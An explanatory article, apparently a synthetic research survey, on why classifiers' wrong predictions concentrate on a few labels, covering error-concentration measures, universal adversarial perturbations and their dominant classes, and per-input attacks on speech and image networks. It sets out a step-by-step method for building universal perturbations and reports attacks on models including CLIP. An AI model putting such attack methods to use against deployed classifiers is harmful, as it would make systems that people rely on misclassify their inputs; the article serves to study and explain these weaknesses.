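# Why classifiers' wrong predictions concentrate on a few labels

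## What error concentration is and how to measure it

A voice-command classifier takes a short recording and returns one label from a fixed list: a command such as "left" or "stop", or "unknown" for any other word. Suppose a classifier gets nine commands in ten right in a quiet room but makes many more mistakes beside a busy road. It labels most of the noisy commands "unknown", whichever word the speaker used, rather than scattering its mistakes across other labels, such as "go" for "stop".

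Error concentration occurs when a large share of a classifier's wrong predictions go to one or a few labels. The label that receives the errors can be an ordinary one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled almost every photograph "bottle" when strong random noise was added. This is close to total collapse, the extreme case in which a classifier gives nearly every input the same label.

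Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, does not measure whether errors concentrate on a few labels. Two voice-command programs may each fail on half of all noisy commands, but when they fail, one carries out the wrong command and the other does nothing. The causes of concentration also differ between speech and images, and between deliberate attacks and ordinary noise, so it helps to define what to count before asking why concentration happens.

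### From input to label

The classifiers at issue are mostly neural networks, which compute a label in stages. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small speech network that makes a convenient example. Its input is one second of sound, stored as 16,000 numbers. A fixed calculation turns these into a table of 99 time steps by 40 coefficients, which describe the mix of low and high frequencies at each moment. Two convolutional layers then slide small learned filters over the table and produce features: internal numbers that training has shaped so that different words come out different. A further layer computes one score per label, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Finally the softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers p that add up to one:

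pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label with the highest p wins.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's computation as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ produces the features of an input x and h turns those features into label probabilities. The function h divides the feature space into regions, one for each label, and the classifier predicts the label whose region contains the input's features.

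Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label with the largest logit is still the prediction, however small its lead. Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "unknown", 1.0 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". The softmax values are about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The network predicts "unknown" even though the other two labels together have about 60% of the probability. If a thousand noisy recordings all produce the same small lead for "unknown", the network predicts "unknown" for every one of them.

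One could instead draw each answer at random, in proportion to the softmax values. Geirhos and colleagues considered this, together with a higher softmax temperature, which means dividing all logits by a constant to make the softmax values more even. The answers then spread over more labels, but the random draw adds no information about the picture, and accuracy drops dramatically.

### Errors in a confusion matrix

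A confusion matrix is a table that counts test predictions by true label and predicted label. Here, as in *Which Anatomy Matters Under Limited Labels?* (2026), each row represents a true label and each column a predicted label. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the number of inputs with true label i and predicted label j. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, where i = j.

Recall for label i is the share of its row that lies on the diagonal, Cᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ. For "left", it is the fraction of "left" recordings that the classifier labelled "left". Precision is the share of its column that lies on the diagonal, Cᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Cⱼᵢ, or the fraction of "left" answers that were correct. Two common scores average over labels: balanced accuracy uses only recall, and macro-F1 uses both recall and precision. Some papers swap the axes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions in the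 rows, so the axes are worth checking before working out which label was mistaken for which.

Ordinary confusion and error concentration look different in this table. Words that sound alike produce isolated high cells off the diagonal. *Sub-mW Keyword Spotting on an MCU* (2022), a study of speech recognition on very low-power chips, found this pattern between "no" and "go" and between "down" and "no". Error concentration fills a column, because inputs from many rows get the same predicted label.

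A column of this kind appeared in *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* (2016), which compared recognisers with human listeners on speech sounds in white noise. One recogniser, based on hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, labelled most sounds /s/ once the noise was about as strong as the speech. Human listeners also made errors, but even in much heavier noise they confused sounds within two groups, voiced (the vocal cords vibrate) and unvoiced (they don't).

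The next table shows invented results for a test of 1,200 noisy recordings, 100 for each of twelve labels. The classifier gets half of the recordings wrong.

| Label | Recordings | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions of this label | All predictions of this label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 100 | 90 | 420 | 510 | 90% | 18% |
| "left" | 100 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 60% | 33% |
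| each of the other ten | 100 | 45 | 6 | 51 | 45% | 88% |
| all twelve | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | | |

This classifier has its highest recall on "unknown" but also its lowest precision, since only 90 of its 510 "unknown" answers are right. A classifier that always answered "unknown" would reach 100% recall on that label. Opitz uses "prevalence" for how often a label is true (here 100 times) and "bias" for how often the classifier predicts it (here 510 times). Nielen and colleagues use "prediction bias" for the corresponding skew across all labels, where some are predicted too often and others too rarely.

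### Corruptions, attacks and catch-all classes

A corruption is damage to the input that no attacker has optimised, such as noise, blur or fog. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has computed in order to make a particular classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each, and they treat the contrast as one between the average case and the worst case. For corruptions they take the expected accuracy over a set of them,

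E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where c is a corruption, x an input and y its true label. For attacks the usual measure is the lowest accuracy that a change δ can bring about while its size stays below a budget b,

min P( f(x + δ) = y ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b.

As written, the formula for attacks picks a single δ for all inputs. This δ is a universal perturbation, a small fixed change that makes a classifier err on many different inputs. Many other attacks compute a new δ for each input.

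The distinction affects what we can infer from concentrated errors. If a classifier gives nearly all foggy photographs the same label, the explanation must lie in the classifier and in what fog does to photographs. After an attack, another possible cause is the search procedure that produced δ, which may have steered inputs towards some labels more than others.

A catch-all class is a label for whatever fits no other class, such as "unknown", "silence", "background" or "no object". Voice-command systems need such labels because a microphone that is always on picks up mostly silence, background noise and speech meant for somebody else. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced a widely used collection of one-second recordings. Its standard task has ten command words plus "unknown" and "silence", and Vadillo and colleagues trained their network on these twelve labels.

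The members of "unknown" have little in common beyond not being commands. In *Sub-mW Keyword Spotting on an MCU*, the label pooled 25 different words, some of which sounded similar to the ten targets, and it was the hardest label to classify in the full-precision system. A catch-all label can still collect wrong predictions under noise, because error concentration is measured down the label's column in the confusion matrix, whereas recognition of its true members is measured along its row.

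### Predictions, errors and confidence

Researchers use the word "entropy" for the spread of several different distributions over labels, and the figures are easy to mix up.

The distribution of all predictions shows how often the classifier predicts each label across a test set, counting both correct and wrong predictions. In the invented test, "unknown" makes up 510 of 1,200 predictions, or 42.5%. Geirhos and colleagues measured the spread of this distribution.

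The distribution of wrong predictions leaves out the diagonal of the confusion matrix. Here "unknown" accounts for 420 of the 600 wrong predictions, or 70%. Vadillo and colleagues report this distribution only for recordings that the network classified correctly before they added a perturbation, which excludes errors it already made. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) use a similar filter for one version of their benchmark, keeping only inputs that every classifier in a pool labels correctly before corruption.

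How much the distribution of wrong predictions differs from the distribution of all predictions depends on accuracy. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on twelve equally common labels, and all its errors are predictions of one label, "unknown", that label would still make up only about 13% of all predictions, compared with a true share of 8%. The concentration would be hard to notice from the distribution of all predictions alone. As accuracy falls, errors make up more of the predictions, so the two distributions become more similar.

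Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels for a single input. It is low when nearly all of the probability is on one label. It does not measure whether different inputs get the same label. Suppose the softmax value is 0.15 for "unknown" and about 0.077 for each of the other eleven labels. The entropy is then 3.55 bits, just under the maximum of 3.58 for twelve labels, so the network is about as unsure as it can be. If every noisy recording leads to these same values, every answer is "unknown", and the distribution of predictions has an entropy of zero. A network can also be almost certain about each input and still spread its answers evenly over the labels.

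*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, describes a theoretical case in which a classifier is unsure but gives the same answer for all inputs far enough from the familiar data. Under the paper's assumptions, the softmax outputs for these inputs all approach one fixed output, and hence one label. The analysis also assumes that the model's confidence in that label equals the label's true frequency among the shifted data, which is below 100%.

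Another measure in use, often called marginal entropy, averages the softmax outputs over a whole test set and takes the entropy of that average. For the unsure network that always answers "unknown", this gives 3.55 bits. Marginal entropy can therefore miss a total collapse that a count of the predicted labels would reveal.

### The measures and a worked example

Top-class share is the fraction of all predictions that go to the most predicted label. If a classifier predicts label k a total of nₖ times among N predictions, then

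top-class share = maxₖ nₖ / N.

Response distribution entropy takes every label into account. It is the Shannon entropy of the predicted labels,

H = −Σₖ (nₖ / N) log₂ (nₖ / N),

where labels that never come out contribute nothing. With K labels the maximum is log₂ K, which a classifier reaches by using all labels equally often. Geirhos and colleagues worked with 16 categories, so their scale ran from four bits down to zero, the value for a network or a person who gives one answer to everything.

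The same formula works on errors alone. If mₖ of the M wrong predictions go to label k, the entropy of the errors is

H(errors) = −Σₖ (mₖ / M) log₂ (mₖ / M),

and the effective number of wrong labels is 2 to the power of H(errors).

The conversion comes from ecology, where researchers want to know how diverse a community is and not only how many species it contains. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and that taking its exponential (2 to the power of the entropy) gives the number of types that a perfectly balanced collection would need for the same diversity. Three effective labels means that the errors are as concentrated as if they fell evenly on three labels.

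In the invented test there are 600 errors. "Unknown" takes 420 of them (a share of 0.70), "left" takes 120 (0.20), and each of the other ten labels takes 6 (0.01). The contributions to the entropy are

- "unknown": −0.70 × log₂ 0.70 ≈ 0.36 bits
- "left": −0.20 × log₂ 0.20 ≈ 0.46 bits
- the other ten together: −10 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.66 bits

and they add up to about 1.49 bits, against a maximum of log₂ 12, about 3.58. Two to the power of 1.49 is about 2.8. Twelve labels occur among the errors, but the errors are as concentrated as if they fell evenly on fewer than three. The distribution of all 1,200 predictions has an entropy of 2.87 bits, or 7.3 effective labels, because the correct answers even it out.

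The ten rare labels receive a tenth of the errors but contribute the largest part of the entropy, which may be too much weight for anyone who cares mainly about the top label. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places the effective number in a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. Economists have used the reciprocals of these numbers to measure concentration. Order 0 counts the labels that occur, here 12. Order 1 gives the earlier figure of 2.8. Order 2 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, here 1.9. As the order rises further, the value approaches one divided by the largest share, here 1.4.

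Reporting the largest share alongside the effective number is sensible because neither determines the other. If one label accounts for 70% of the errors and a second accounts for the rest, the effective number is 1.8. If the remaining 30% is instead spread evenly over eleven labels, the effective number is 3.8.

Vadillo and colleagues set formal thresholds for calling a label dominant and published the label frequencies from their experiments. With one of their universal perturbations, 94% of the newly misclassified recordings were labeled "left", which comes to about 1.3 effective labels. With another, 50% were labeled "unknown" and 45% "left", which comes to about 2.4 effective labels.

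An effective number close to 1 for all predictions indicates total collapse, which Nielen and colleagues call "model collapse". Similar phrases have other meanings in machine learning. "Class collapse" usually means that all members of a class come to share one internal representation. "Neural collapse" is a regular geometry that features form late in training. "Mode collapse" describes a generator whose output has little variety.

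### What to compare the figure with

The first step is to compare a classifier's errors on corrupted data with its errors on clean data, because some labels receive more than their share of errors even without corruption. Islam and colleagues sort the predicted labels from most to least frequent, then plot their frequencies for clean, lightly corrupted and heavily corrupted inputs and give the entropy of each distribution. For pixelated photographs, the curve steepens and the entropy falls as the corruption grows. The curves combine predictions from several classifiers (four for photographs), so a single network's curve could look different.

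True label frequencies matter as much. Warden's standard test gives each of the twelve labels about 8.3% of the recordings, so a classifier that predicts one label much more or less often than that is skewed. In a kitchen, the same predictions might be correct, because most of the sound is silence or unrelated talk, and a good classifier would use a catch-all label for most of it.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, show what can go wrong without this comparison. They tested 15 pretrained image models on white blood cells and used marginal entropy to try to pick the best one for a new laboratory without any labels. With equal numbers of each cell type, this rule did almost as well as choosing with the true labels. But real blood samples contain far more of some cell types than of others, so low entropy may simply reflect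 the true proportions. On samples with skewed proportions, the rule's choice scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best available model.

How much skew a top-class share indicates depends on the number of labels. In one test by Nielen and colleagues, a model with two labels called 62.8% of tissue images normal when 49.8% were, which is a moderate skew. In another, a model with 1,000 labels labeled 25.5% of foggy photographs "geyser" when only 0.2% showed geysers, so it predicted geysers more than a hundred times as often as they appeared.

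Small samples also make errors look concentrated. M errors can fall on at most M labels, so their entropy cannot exceed log₂ M. Ten errors from a classifier with 1,000 labels have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits, while the maximum for 1,000 labels is almost 10 bits. A classifier usually makes far fewer errors on clean data than on noisy data, so a fair comparison should use the same number of errors from each. The maximum also drops when all the errors come from one true class. If a test contains only "stop" recordings, "stop" can never be a wrong answer, so the maximum for a classifier with twelve labels is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

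## Universal perturbations and their dominant classes

An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and then adds it to every photograph or recording. The usual method does not target a particular wrong label, yet most of the errors tend to go to one or two labels.

### How to build a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They look for a perturbation v that meets two conditions:

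‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ r

The limit ξ keeps v too small for a person to notice easily. The attacker's target fooling rate, r, is the share of inputs whose predicted label should change when v is added.

The construction starts with v = 0 and a set of sample inputs, which it takes one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the input. If the label has already changed, go on to the next input.
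2. Otherwise, compute the smallest extra step that carries the input over the nearest decision boundary, the edge of the region in which the classifier gives the current label.
3. Add this step to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, project it back, which means replacing it with the closest perturbation of allowed size. For a limit on total length, this shrinks v. For a limit on each pixel, it cuts off whatever exceeds the limit.
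5. Go on to the next input, and keep passing through the set until the fooling rate reaches r.

An earlier attack called DeepFool does the work in step 2. It treats the decision boundaries near an input as flat. If sᵢ is the classifier's score for the current label and sⱼ its score for another label, the estimated distance to the boundary with label j is

dⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖∇sⱼ − ∇sᵢ‖,

where the gradient ∇ measures how fast a score changes as the input changes. DeepFool steps towards the label with the smallest distance and repeats this until the prediction changes.

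A label can be close because its score reacts strongly to small changes in the input. Suppose a recording of "stop" scores 2 points higher for "stop" than for "go", and 3 points higher than for "left". If the gradient differences have lengths 4 for "go" and 10 for "left", the boundary with "go" is 0.5 away and the boundary with "left" is 0.3 away. The attack therefore pushes the recording toward "left", although "go" has the second-highest score.

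Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations from 10,000 training images, letting each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the fooling rate ranged from 78% to 94% across six networks. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per label, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

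### From many classes to a few labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues graphed how a universal perturbation changed GoogLeNet's predictions. Each label was a node, and an arrow ran from label i to label j if the perturbation made GoogLeNet classify most images of class i as j. The graph split into separate groups, and in each group most arrows led to the same label.

This graph shows each class's main destination but not how many errors each label receives. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) measured the share of predictions each label received under a stronger universal perturbation, using nine ImageNet networks, three of them vision transformers. The most common label's share ranged from 35% for AlexNet to 93% for VGG19, whereas an even spread would give each label 0.1%. For ResNet-50, the most common label received 51% of predictions, and the top three together received 83%.

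Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that the dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of all possible images, which would make these labels good candidates for fooling the classifier on most images.

Vadillo and colleagues did, in a study of speech commands, and they also gave the phenomenon a formal definition. For a perturbation v, let

t(i → a) = P( f(x + v) = a, given f(x) = i )

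p(b) = P( f(x + v) = b, given f(x) ≠ b ).

Label a is an attractor class for class i if t(i → a) is at least α. Label b is a dominant class if p(b) is at least β. An alternative definition instead requires b to be an attractor for at least a share ζ of the other classes. With k labels, each threshold must exceed 1/(k − 1), the share each wrong label would get if every input changed its label and the changes were spread evenly. Vadillo and colleagues set all three thresholds to one third, so with twelve labels, a dominant class under the alternative definition must be an attractor for at least four of the other eleven.

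The formula for p(b) also counts inputs whose label does not change. If v changes 42% of the labels and sends 90% of those inputs to "left", then p("left") is about 38%, just over the threshold. If the changes split evenly between "left" and "unknown", each gets about 21% and neither reaches the threshold. Vadillo and colleagues call both labels dominant in such a case when they discuss their results, which fits a threshold on the share of errors better than one on p(b).

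### The speech-command experiment

Vadillo and colleagues attacked the small twelve-label convolutional network described earlier, which classified 85.52% of test recordings correctly before the attack. They built each perturbation from 1,200 recordings, 100 per label, in at most five passes. Their version of the algorithm keeps a new step only if it raises the fooling rate over the whole sample. They limited each perturbation's length to 0.1 and added the perturbation directly to the sound wave, whose 16,000 values each lie between −1 and 1.

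They made ten perturbations this way and tested them on new recordings. "Left" or "unknown" dominated in nine of the ten, sometimes both. In the tenth, 92% of the errors went to "up".

They then excluded "left" from the search. DeepFool skipped that label's boundaries, and the algorithm rejected any step that made the classifier label the current recording "left". "Unknown" then dominated in nine of ten perturbations. When they excluded both labels, other labels dominated.

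| Barred labels | Most common wrong label, in ten perturbations | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | "left" 6, "unknown" 3, "up" 1 | 37.9% |
| "left" | "unknown" 9, "up" 1 | 34.9% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" 7, "right" 2, "go" 1 | 33.8% |

Excluding the two dominant labels lowered the average fooling rate by only about four percentage points, so the attack does not depend on them. With both excluded, one other label still accounted for 77% to 95% of the errors in each run.

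Recordings that already belonged to the dominant class mostly kept their label, with fooling rates close to zero. The perturbation pushes them further into that class's region. An attack that moves everything towards "left" therefore barely changes the recall for "left" but greatly lowers its precision.

### Do dominant classes take up more space?

To test whether labels dominate because they occupy large regions of the input space, Vadillo and colleagues drew one million random waveforms, picking each value uniformly between −1 and 1. The network labelled all of them "silence". By this measure "silence" fills nearly the whole input space, but it was not dominant under any of the universal perturbations. The amount of space a label occupies therefore does not explain its dominance.

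Random waveforms of this kind sound like loud static and lie far from any recording of speech, so they are a weak test of the guess if only the space around real inputs matters. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to real inputs in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their universal perturbation made the image network VGG16 label 90.1% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs "brain coral". When they added random noise to the photographs instead, 42.7% changed their label, but only 50 photographs, or 0.1%, were labelled "brain coral". If that label filled most of the space around ordinary photographs, random noise should have produced it far more often.

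Zhang and colleagues also built perturbations from the images of a single class. These worked almost as well as perturbations built from all classes, and repeated runs mostly led to the same dominant label. The dominant label changed when they used a different class, even though the sizes of the regions in the network stayed the same. Region size therefore cannot be the main cause.

These tests are evidence against total volume as the explanation for dominant classes. A region with little volume could still lie close to many real inputs in a few directions that random noise would almost never hit.

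### The perturbation looks like the dominant class

A universal perturbation is itself a valid input, so one can ask the network to classify it alone. Vadillo and colleagues found that their network assigned each perturbation to its dominant class with high confidence. They followed three quantities while the algorithm built a perturbation: the fooling rate, the share of inputs that went to the dominant class, and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that class. During the first pass over the sample, the average correlations across the ten perturbations were

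- 0.79 between the fooling rate and the confidence,
- 0.87 between the fooling rate and the share going to the dominant class,
- 0.91 between that share and the confidence.

Correlations like these are weak evidence of a cause, because all three quantities tend to grow as the perturbation is developed. Vadillo and colleagues therefore started from faint random noise and adjusted it, within the same size limit, with the sole aim of making the network more confident that the noise itself belonged to a chosen class. This procedure used no speech recordings. They repeated it 100 times for each of the twelve labels and then added the resulting perturbations to real recordings.

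The noise worked as a universal perturbation for every label. Depending on the label, between 83% and 96% of the fooled recordings were classified as the chosen label. But the average fooling rate varied a good deal. It was 32.6% for perturbations made to look like "left" and 30.3% for "unknown", compared with 16.9% for "yes". The rate for "left" is not far below the 37.9% that the full algorithm achieved using 1,200 recordings.

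Vadillo and colleagues conclude that some classes become dominant because the network is more sensitive to their features. The ranking by fooling rate fits most of their earlier results. "Left" and "unknown" rank highest, and "up", the usual dominant class when those two are barred, is third at 25.5%. The fit is weaker further down, where "stop" (25.1%) never became dominant but ranks above "right" (23.3%) and "go" (23.0%), which did.

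Ye and colleagues obtained a similar result for images. They made perturbations for VGG16 that targeted each of ten random labels and "brain coral", the label that dominated when they set no target. The perturbations moved between 73% and 84% of images to the target when it was a random label, and 94% when it was "brain coral". The untargeted search had apparently found the easiest label to target.

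How easy a label is to reach also depends on the network. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a study of universal attacks with a chosen target, a ResNet labeled 95.3% of small photographs "bicycle" when that was the target, but only 14.6% "road" when the target was "road". Under the same attack, a vision transformer labeled 93.1% "road".

Sensitivity describes the pattern but doesn't explain why training made this network so sensitive to "left". Accuracy on clean recordings doesn't explain it either. "Unknown" had the lowest recall of all twelve labels, 66.4%, while "left" had 89.8%, above the average.

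### Shared directions near the boundaries

A single perturbation of limited size can fool a classifier on many inputs only if their decision boundaries lie in similar directions. Suppose 100 inputs each need a step of length 1 to cross a boundary, and these steps are all at right angles to one another. Their sum has length 10. Scaling it down to meet a size limit of 1 leaves only a tenth of each input's step, too little to cross any of the boundaries. If all 100 steps point the same way, the scaled sum equals the full step each input needs.

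Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that real networks are closer to the favourable case. A random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph, but their universal perturbation, with a length of 2,000, fooled the CaffeNet network on about 85% of photographs.

They then computed the smallest label-changing step for each of many photographs and applied singular value decomposition to these steps. This technique finds directions, called singular vectors, and ranks them by how much of the collection they account for. The importance of the directions fell off quickly, so many steps were mixtures of the same few directions. A random mixture of the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for entirely random perturbations of the same length.

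Vadillo and colleagues repeated the analysis for speech and also asked which label lies in these directions. They found no small set of shared directions in the raw sound waves, but they did find one after converting the sounds into the table of coefficients that the network works on. About 150 singular vectors held most of the relevant information there. But random noise also gave a small set of directions after the conversion, so the conversion produces some of this structure.

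For this reason they compared singular vectors from DeepFool steps with singular vectors from random noise. They drew random mixtures of up to the first 100 vectors of each kind, scaled them to about the length of the universal perturbations in this table, and added them to recordings. The DeepFool mixtures fooled the network on about 48% of recordings, and the noise mixtures on 17%. With 500 vectors in the mix, the DeepFool rate fell to about 18%, so few directions are useful.

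When they used the singular vectors one at a time, the dominant classes reappeared. With 84% of the first 50 vectors from DeepFool steps, more than half of the fooled recordings were classified as "left" or "unknown". The same was true of 32% of the first 50 vectors from noise.

DeepFool computed each of these steps for one recording, independently of any shared perturbation. The boundaries with "left" and "unknown" must therefore already have been close to many recordings, in similar directions. The algorithm for universal perturbations adds up steps and keeps those that fool more recordings, so it follows these directions. This supports a narrower form of the 2017 guess, that how a region lies relative to real inputs matters much more than its total size.

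### The perturbation as signal, the image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal perturbation carries strong features of its own and that, for the network, the image acts as background noise. People, by contrast, see the perturbation as a little noise on the photograph.

They feed the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and record all 1,000 logits each time. Then they measure how strongly the logits for the sum correlate with the logits for each part. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's output.

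They first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph had the higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those of the image alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, but less clearly. The evidence is therefore weaker for untargeted perturbations, which matter most here because dominant classes are a puzzle only for them.

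If images are only background, it should hardly matter which images an attacker uses to build the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues built targeted perturbations from three unrelated photo collections and tested them on ImageNet. On VGG16, between 73% and 75% of images went to the target label, the same as with ImageNet's own training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as background, however, so the attack needs something like natural photographs, and the comparison of images with noise is not exact.

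Zhang and colleagues extended the account to untargeted perturbations in their 2021 work on "brain coral". They ranked the labels by logit, first for the perturbation alone and then averaged over the perturbed photographs. The two rankings matched almost exactly. In the network's first few layers, the internal response to a perturbed photograph was more like the response to the clean photograph, but in most later layers it was more like the response to the perturbation alone.

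Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity spreads over the units of a layer in seven image networks. Targeted universal perturbations made the activity more uneven, especially in deep layers, as one would expect if a few strong features decide the result. They then generated inputs with unusually uneven activity and retrained the networks to classify them correctly. The share of perturbed images classified as the attacker's label fell from 79% to 3% on average. The retraining used no universal perturbations, so its success suggests that the attack relies on a few features outweighing the rest.

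*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) provides further support with an attack that uses a fixed pattern and needs no training or optimisation. Nearly all the networks it tested assigned many of the altered images to the same few labels, such as "shower curtain". Because no algorithm had steered the pattern towards a nearby boundary, the concentration must come from how the networks respond to the pattern itself. The paper suggests that the pattern may dominate the features of the whole image.

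Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on neural collapse. Part of neural collapse is that the features of all images in a class become nearly identical, so a change that moves one member of the class will probably move the others. Their attack uses no labels and pushes each image's features away from their original position. The features of different images then gathered around one new direction, and in all nine networks the most common label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. Neural collapse helps explain why a whole class moves together, but shared directions or dominant features are still needed to explain why separate classes move to the same place.

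The two accounts are compatible. If adding v raises the score of "left" for nearly every recording, v points in a direction shared by many recordings, and the network is likely to label v itself "left". Vadillo and colleagues list a unified account as future work.

### Newer attacks and models

Dominant labels also appear in far simpler attacks. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, optimised a tiny image filter, a grid of 5 by 5 numbers for each colour channel, to make ResNet-50 misclassify images. The filter is the same for every image, but the change it makes depends on the image. With a weak filter, 39.1% of successful attacks produced the label "window screen", and the next most common label accounted for only 1.6%. A stronger filter favoured "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The two filters shared none of their five most common labels. Which labels dominate therefore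 depends on the perturbation and its strength, not on the network alone.

Pathology models provide a possible counterexample. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked large pretrained models that turn tissue images into features. A simple classifier then uses these features to predict one of nine tissue types. Their perturbation pushed the features of different images into a tight cluster and cut accuracy on one model to 12.3%. Yet they report that the probability spread more evenly over all the wrong classes, with no consistent peak at any of them.

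A classifier's errors can still concentrate on a few labels when it spreads probability evenly for each image, as in the earlier example of the unsure network that always answers "unknown". If the nine types were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 11.1%, close to what Wang and colleagues measured. Counting the predicted labels would show whether the errors were concentrated.

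For vision-language models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. These models score how well an image matches a text, so they can classify images by comparing them with a list of class names. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a universal patch for infrared images on CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. In the published examples, CLIP labeled pictures of people as "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" or "frisbee". The wrong answers repeat, but half a dozen examples are too few to estimate a distribution. Other attacks, such as the one in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), aim to disrupt image-text matching in general. When a task has no fixed list of labels, the definition of a dominant class does not directly apply.

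*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) used the same step-by-step construction, along with a new method, against networks that classify environmental sounds and speech. The new method succeeded on more than 83% of inputs even without a target label, but that rate doesn't show which wrong labels the networks produced. The detailed findings on "left" and "unknown" come from one small network and one twelve-label task, and may not carry over to large current speech models.

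### Attacks tailored to a single input

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, and the errors they cause also follow a pattern. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. The attack did not aim for any particular label, but it made the classifier label almost half of the dogs as cats and more than 40% of the cats as dogs.

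Hou and colleagues explain this with the gradient that such attacks follow. For a classifier that is right on clean data, the attack moves the features of an input in the direction

Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ, summed over all wrong labels j,

where pⱼ is the softmax value of label j and wⱼ is the set of weights that computes its logit. Each wrong label pulls in proportion to the probability it already has. If a photograph of a dog gets 0.08 for "cat" and 0.005 for "truck", the pull towards "cat" is sixteen times as strong, provided the weights are of similar size, as Hou and colleagues found them to be.

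The wrong label an attack produces depends on what the input already resembles. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an untargeted attack was tested on handwritten digits. When it caused a 4 to be misclassified, the wrong label was 9 in 53.5% of cases, and when it caused a 1 to be misclassified, the wrong label was 7 in 33%. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 attacked images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the five most likely labels for the original photograph. About 84% of the dog images were misclassified as another breed of dog, although dogs make up only 13% of ImageNet's labels.

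Perturbations made for single images also lack the features that universal ones contain. When Zhang and colleagues fed them to the network alone, the logits were only weakly related to those of the attacked image. Each perturbation changes the label only when combined with the image it was made for.

In a confusion matrix, these attacks produce high values for pairs of similar classes, but not necessarily throughout a column. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds on every image. Dogs then account for 10% of all errors. If half of them are misclassified as cats, this adds only 5% of all errors to the "cat" column, less than the 10% that each label would get from an even spread. "Cat" would become dominant only if images from several other classes were also often misclassified as cats. For the handwritten digits, if each digit contributed the same number of errors, "9" would receive about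 15% of them, a mild skew compared with the 90% for "brain coral".

The evidence is limited because these studies mostly sort errors by true class or by groups of similar classes and do not report each wrong label's share of all errors. Their results suggest that when attacks are tailored to single inputs, the errors for each true class concentrate on labels that resemble it, and that errors across the whole test set concentrate much less on one label.

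## What a network answers when the input carries little signal

Corruptions such as noise, blur and low contrast can concentrate errors as strongly as a universal perturbation, while also removing much of the information a classifier needs. When little information remains, a sensible guess is the most common label. Networks sometimes predict that label, but sometimes predict one that is not especially common.

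### People and networks on the same degraded pictures

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had people and three image networks sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. Every category had the same number of pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a flash of visual noise that limited further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The researchers told them to guess when unsure, so they almost always gave an answer, as networks do.

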